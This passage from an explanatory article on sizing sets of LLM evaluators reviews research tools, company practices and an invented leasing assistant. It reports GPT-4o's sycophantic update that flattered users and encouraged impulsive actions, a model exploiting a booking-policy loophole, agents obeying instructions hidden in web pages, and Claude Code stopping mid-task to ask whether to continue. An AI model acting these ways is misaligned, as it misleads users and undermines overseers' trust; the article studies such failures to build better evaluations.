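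For each edit, GPT-4 proposed criteria and wrote functions to check them, using plain code or a yes-or-no question to a language model. The paper calls these functions assertions, and each one is an evaluator. The researchers tested the method on nine LLM pipelines for jobs such as reviewing code and summarising lectures. GPT-4 produced between 15 and 106 candidate assertions from each pipeline's history. Many were duplicates, including five for the code reviewer that checked whether the response was concise.

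SPADE then chose a smaller set with the help of about 75 outputs per pipeline that people had labelled good or bad. It solved this problem:

minimise the number of assertions, subject to coverage ≥ 60% and false failure rate ≤ 25%

Coverage here is the share of bad outputs that at least one chosen assertion flags. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one of them flags.

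Between one and four assertions were enough to meet both limits. The sets averaged two assertions and covered an average of 75% of the bad outputs. Even Shankar's range looks high by comparison, but each pipeline had only about 35 bad outputs, and an assertion for a failure that wasn't among them wouldn't have helped meet the limits. On average, the method left out 44% of the candidates even though they were accurate enough and, according to GPT-4, checked for something the chosen ones didn't.

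A second version of SPADE tried to drop an assertion only if one it kept would catch the same failures. For example, a check that the output is a JSON list with at least two items makes a separate check for a JSON list unnecessary. This version kept 7 to 40 assertions per pipeline, with an average of 19. They caught 93% of the bad outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones. Keeping every assertion that individually met the false failure limit would have wrongly flagged 32% of the good outputs, because false alarms from many assertions add up.

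The same nine pipelines needed about two assertions to catch most of the failures in a small sample, or about 19 to include every usable check GPT-4 had written from the prompt history. GPT-4 missed some duplicates, so 19 is probably too high. A real product would probably need more than two, because the samples were so small.

Both coverage figures are also optimistic. SPADE measured them on the same outputs it had used to choose the assertions, and a bad output counted as covered even if an assertion flagged it for the wrong reason.

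### Newer tools

Later systems use different measures of whether a set of evaluators is good enough. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a set predicts people's overall ratings. It generates judges, adds existing metrics from a library, and uses regression to find the combination that best predicts the ratings. The paper compares sets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 evaluators on five tasks.

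The best number of metrics was 1 for chatbot replies, 3 for product descriptions, 10 for simplified sentences, and 20 for both code completion and travel planning. With five metrics, the rank correlation with the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, was at most 0.034 below the best result on any task. Ryan and colleagues made five the default, partly because more metrics cost more to run.

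Five is within Shankar's range, but this test can't show that five evaluators cover a product's failures. An evaluator for a rare failure barely improves the prediction of overall ratings, even if the failure is serious. The correlations with five metrics were modest, from about 0.15 to 0.47, so the ratings depended on a lot that the metrics didn't measure.

*Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also examines coverage. It describes a system that reads a product's source code, asks the developers questions, and proposes metrics without any labelled outputs. The researchers tested the system on three pipelines, two for auditing and one for answering scientific questions. They listed six to ten ways each pipeline could fail and had a language model decide whether at least one metric addressed each failure. They also cut each set of metrics to eight, the number that AutoMetrics produced.

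| Pipeline | Metrics in the full set | Coverage | Coverage with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping accounts | 14 | 80% | 70% |
| Scientific questions | 13 | 100% | 67% |
| Assessing audit risk | 12 | 83% | 83% |

Cutting the sets to eight evaluators lost coverage of anywhere from none to a third of the listed failures. But the lists contain failures the researchers thought of in advance, and an evaluator meant to address a failure can still miss it in practice. The coverage scores also depend heavily on the model that assigns them. When Gupta and colleagues switched models, one rival system's coverage of account grouping rose from 30% to 80%.

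*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) compares how much a pool of candidate criteria covers with how much is still covered after some are selected without a reference to check against. It concludes that the main limit on criteria written by language models is ranking them rather than generating them. A team that asks a model for thirty possible evaluators should therefore use real complaints to decide which five to keep.

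### Which result comes closest to testing the claim

| Source | What it counts | Size of the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLibra (Zhu and colleagues) | Points in people's comments | About 6 to 10 | 60% to 88% |
| PromptEvals (Vir and colleagues) | Requirements in one prompt | Median of 5 | Not measured |
| SPADE (Shankar and colleagues), smallest sets | Outputs that people labelled bad | 1 to 4 | 60% to 100% |
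| SPADE, larger sets | Outputs that people labelled bad | 7 to 40 | 62% to 100% |

AutoLibra comes closest to testing whether a few evaluators cover most problems. It starts from what people noticed in runs, varies the number of evaluators, and checks the result on runs it hasn't used. Its range of 6 to 10 evaluators overlaps with the top of Shankar's range. The result suggests that a small set can cover most of what people mention, but on Sotopia even the best set missed 40% of it.

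Shankar's judges are for failures that persist after prompt fixes. SPADE fits that condition better than AutoLibra does, because developers had already revised the prompts behind its labelled outputs, in most cases several times. Nearly half of those outputs were still bad, though the models are now old. AutoLibra's main experiments took the agents as they were, so some of the 6 to 10 metrics may describe failures that a better prompt would have removed.

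Zhu and colleagues tested an agent on a puzzle game, Baba Is AI. Over three rounds, they rewrote the agent's prompt to improve its scores on a set of metrics and added new metrics where needed. Coverage rose from 65% with four metrics to 92% with nine, but because the prompt also changed, it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the extra metrics. The agent improved on all nine, but its highest final score on any of them was 88%, so every failure became less common but none disappeared.

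That agent ran on GPT-4o, which was already bad at the game, so a current model in an ordinary product might well clear several of the nine. A team can check this for its own product by finishing its prompt fixes and then measuring coverage with complaints from later conversations.

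## Products that need more evaluators or fewer

Some companies report hundreds or thousands of evals, far more than Shankar's four to seven judges, while at least one well-known team reportedly had none. The large numbers are mostly counts of tests or examples, so they are of little use in estimating how many judges a product needs.

### Hundreds of tests at Rechat

Lucy, the assistant in Rechat's software for real estate agents, creates contacts, finds listings, sends emails and builds websites. Husain (2024) recounts in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* that Lucy improved quickly through prompt changes and then stopped improving. Fixing one failure caused others, and the prompt grew long as the team tried to cover every edge case.

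The team then divided the product into features and each feature into scenarios. The listing finder, for example, has three scenarios, in which one listing, several listings or no listings match the request. Each scenario has a request that should trigger it and a line of code that checks the number of results. Some checks apply to every feature, such as one that searches Lucy's replies for internal database IDs, which the prompt says not to reveal.

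To test whether Lucy saves contacts, the team had a language model write 50 instructions to create a contact, each paired with a question that should retrieve the new record.

Rechat had "hundreds" of these tests by March 2024 and kept adding more as users found new ways to make Lucy fail, but many tests can fail for the same reason. A slide from a talk by Husain and Sedgh (2024), *How to construct domain-specific LLM evaluation systems*, shows the results for 27 requests, mostly for reminders and appointments. Lucy failed 21 of them in only two ways, by leaking technical tokens in 17 replies and formatting JSON badly in four. Their chart for the email tool has seven kinds of error, including timeouts, emails that Lucy never created and repeated campaign details. Code can probably detect most of these.

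Neither source gives the number of LLM judges Lucy had, so Rechat's hundreds of tests don't contradict a handful of judges.

### Thousands of evals for one feature

The largest count comes from Claude Code. When Willison (2026) asked about auto mode in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu said, "We have thousands of evals." Auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. A second model checks whether an action is safe and fits what the user asked for.

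She didn't say what she was counting, but it was very likely test cases. Anthropic had also hired outside testers to trick auto mode with malicious inputs. Thousands of cases can test the same model for a few kinds of mistake, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page or leaking data. Anthropic needs that many because a hundred cases can't show that a dangerous mistake is rare.

The team also builds evals for behaviour that annoys users. Wu's examples were Claude Code telling people to go to sleep, and finishing two parts of a five-part job and then asking whether to continue. The team ranks such complaints and works down the list. These evals are closer to Shankar's judges, and a product with so many users could easily have more than seven of them, though Wu gave no number.

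Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives a much smaller count for Descript, whose agent edits videos. Descript built its evals around three dimensions: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well." It uses LLM graders and periodically checks their grades against human judgment. Three is below Shankar's range, but each dimension is much broader than a criterion like "doesn't hand over to a human" and probably includes several criteria.

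In an example from the same guidance, a single test of a customer refund has four graders that check nine conditions in total, including whether the agent showed empathy, verified the customer's identity and finished within ten turns. Only one of the four graders uses a language model. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks taken from real failures. Fifty tasks like this one would have 450 conditions but could still share one judge prompt.

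### The evaluator OpenAI didn't have

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
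|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Expert testing | Staff who know OpenAI's behaviour guidelines talked to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the update | They seemed to like it |

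None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, had published guidelines against sycophantic behavior, and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it hadn't made that work part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the results everywhere else were good, and OpenAI released it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

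The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and A/B tests use the same ratings to measure success. If people reward agreement, training will produce more of it, and that will raise the model's test results. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

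OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to expert testing, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

The new evaluations might not have been enough if their results could not block a release. OpenAI already measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. The incident also shows that a large suite can still lack an evaluator the product needs.

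Error analysis might have found the problem sooner. "Slightly off" is as hard to act on as Husain's note "janky". If the testers had read a hundred conversations and written down what felt off in each, they might well have identified excessive agreement as a category and then built an evaluator for it.

### Working without formal evaluators

The GPT-4o incident also supports informal judgement, since the people who used the model noticed something the automated tests missed. Some teams go further and rely almost entirely on daily use, user metrics and A/B tests. On Lenny's Podcast, Rachitsky recalled a leading Claude Code engineer saying the team didn't do evals and went by "vibes".

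Shankar replied that Claude Code runs on models that Anthropic's other staff had already tested on many coding benchmarks. She was also willing to bet that the team monitored usage and collected its own staff's complaints, which she regards as a form of error analysis. Husain added that coding tools are unusual because their developers are experts in the task and use the product all day, so they need less data and less formal feedback. He warned that many teams say they use their own product but don't use it nearly enough to learn from it. Shankar pointed out that doctors won't put up with bad medical advice all day so that a developer can learn from it.

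Anthropic's later accounts mostly support both sides. Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. The team later added evals, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for over-engineering. Daily use still matters, since a new feature must attract and keep enough users inside Anthropic before its public release. So "no evals" may have been roughly true early on, but it was no longer true by 2026. Husain and Sedgh likewise consider informal checks good enough for a first version, but not for improving it.

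A/B tests measure what users do, which no judge can, but they're slow for a small product. If 10% of the leasing assistant's conversations end in a booked tour, the team needs about 15,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. At 10,000 conversations a month, that takes three months. During the test, half the users get the worse version, and the team won't learn from the result why it was worse.

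Having no LLM judges seems to be common. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who worked on 86 other agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those surveyed answered the question about evaluation methods:

- 74% had people check the outputs.
- 52% used an LLM judge.
- 42% used rule-based checks.

Nearly half of respondents had no judge, but with so few answers, the true share using one could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68%. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no stored set of tasks with expected outputs. One used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent for each client by hand.

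These agents need few evaluators partly because people supervise them closely. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and about half served the company's own employees. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review some outputs. Typically, an expert reviewed the cases where the judge's confidence was low and a random sample of the rest.

A product that has no judges may still need them. In seven of the interviewed teams, experts had to review outputs because the automated tests didn't yet cover enough. The sample also leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and nobody asked how many evaluators each team had.

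For a small product, reading every conversation can take less time than using judges. If a person needs two minutes per conversation and each judge takes six hours a month, as assumed earlier for the leasing assistant, five judges take as much time as reading 900 conversations. Below that monthly volume, the team might as well read them all, and it would also notice failures that no judge checks for. At 10,000 conversations a month, reading them all would take 333 hours.

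### What moves the number

| Factor | Fewer evaluators | More evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per failure | A clumsy sentence | A leaked medical record |
| Distinct tasks | Summarising one kind of document | Contacts, listings, emails and websites |
| Autonomy and tools | Drafts that a person approves | Orders the agent cancels by itself |
| Regulation | Searching a company's lunch menus | Preparing insurance approvals |
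| How soon users notice | Code that won't run | Bad advice that sounds convincing |

If some failure modes are common to all of a product's tasks, each task after the first adds fewer new ones. Suppose a product has five tools with seven failure modes each, the number on Rechat's email chart, and three of the seven are the same for every tool. The product then has 3 + 5 × 4 = 23 distinct failure modes instead of 35.

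Greater autonomy mostly adds code-based checks. For an agent that cancels orders, hamel.dev recommends checking that it chose the right tool, passed the right order number, got a successful response, and changed the order's status before telling the customer. The team should also check that the customer approved the cancellation. This one action therefore has five checks, and none necessarily needs a judge.

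Regulation and slow feedback often occur together. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals. The team learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients, whereas a coding agent's developers can run the code and its tests within minutes. The team also had to spend months collecting and labelling data, because little public data exists in regulated fields.

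The main reasons a product needs more judges are probably that its faults do harm and take a long time to detect. If users notice a fault at once and it does little damage, complaints are an easy substitute for a judge. But users seldom complain about advice they believe, and the people in OpenAI's A/B test liked a model that was bad for some of them.

Advice also differs on whether to write evals before a failure occurs. Anthropic recommends writing them for planned abilities before an agent has them. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail. Anthropic's advice makes most sense for companies that adopt new models quickly, since they can check whether a new model passes tests the old one failed. A leasing company that followed this advice could end up maintaining evaluators for problems its tenants never have.

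### Adding and retiring evaluators

According to hamel.dev, a team should repeat error analysis after a new feature, prompt update, model change or major bug fix, and also after an incident or a sudden rise in complaints. Between full reviews, someone should read 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations. A new product needs a full analysis every week until its failures settle into a pattern, after which once a month may be enough.

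When an evaluator passes every output, Husain and Shankar suggest first trying harder examples. If it still passes them all, the next step depends on its cost and on the harm it guards against. They would retire an expensive judge of general answer quality, or run it about every two weeks. They would keep running a code-based check that contacts save correctly, because it costs almost nothing. A judge that checks whether a legal assistant leaks confidential information should run before every release, even if it has never found a leak.

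Anthropic is more inclined to keep old tests. When an agent passes a set of tasks nearly every time, Anthropic recommends moving them into a regression suite that runs continuously. Its *Continuous evals in CI*, which is about coding agents, recommends adding an eval for every production incident and keeping it in the suite. A company with one incident a month would have 36 of these evals after three years. That's manageable if most are code, like an insurer's check that personal data stays out of its logs, but maintaining 36 LLM judges would take more than one person working full time.

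Before retiring a judge, a team should run it on some old failures. If the judge passes those too, it may have stopped working, and the failures may still be happening.

Fixing one failure can also create the opposite one. When Anthropic worked on web search for Claude, it tested questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, because an agent tested only on the first kind might search for almost everything. Similarly, a team that fixes the leasing assistant's missed handoffs may need a second judge if the assistant starts passing simple questions to a human.

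A better agent can also expose faults in the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such errors and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. In another test, the same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. If an evaluator reports more failures after a model upgrade, the team should read some of them before concluding that the new model is worse.

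Tests can also be too easy to show an improvement. Qodo, which makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests used short coding tasks, while the model had improved on longer ones. Qodo had to build new tests to see the improvement.

### One assistant over a year

The table follows the invented leasing assistant for a year. It starts with the eight evaluators from the earlier ranking, including the judge that checks for unlawful statements about families.

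| Month | What happens | Code-based checks | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The team starts with its existing evaluators | 3 | 5 |
| March | The assistant can now log repair requests. The team adds three checks on the bookings and a judge for emergencies treated as routine | 6 | 6 |
| May | After a prompt fix, the assistant hands over too many simple questions. The team adds a judge for this | 6 | 7 |
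| July | A new model stops ignoring requirements and offering services that don't exist. The team tests both judges on old failures, then retires them | 6 | 5 |
| September | The assistant quotes an old rent and reveals another tenant's balance. The team adds a check for each | 8 | 5 |
| November | The assistant starts serving Spanish speakers. The team adds a check for replies in the wrong language and a judge for the wrong level of formality | 9 | 6 |

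The total rises from 8 evaluators to 15, but the number of judges rises only from 5 to 6, because the team retires two judges and code can detect both of September's failures. Without the retirements, the team would finish the year with 8 judges.

The November change involves more work than the table shows. The team has to test its older judges on Spanish conversations, and someone who knows the language and the culture has to label those conversations.

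This team never uses more than seven judges at once, but by November it has built eight, so it stays within Shankar's range only if retired judges don't count.
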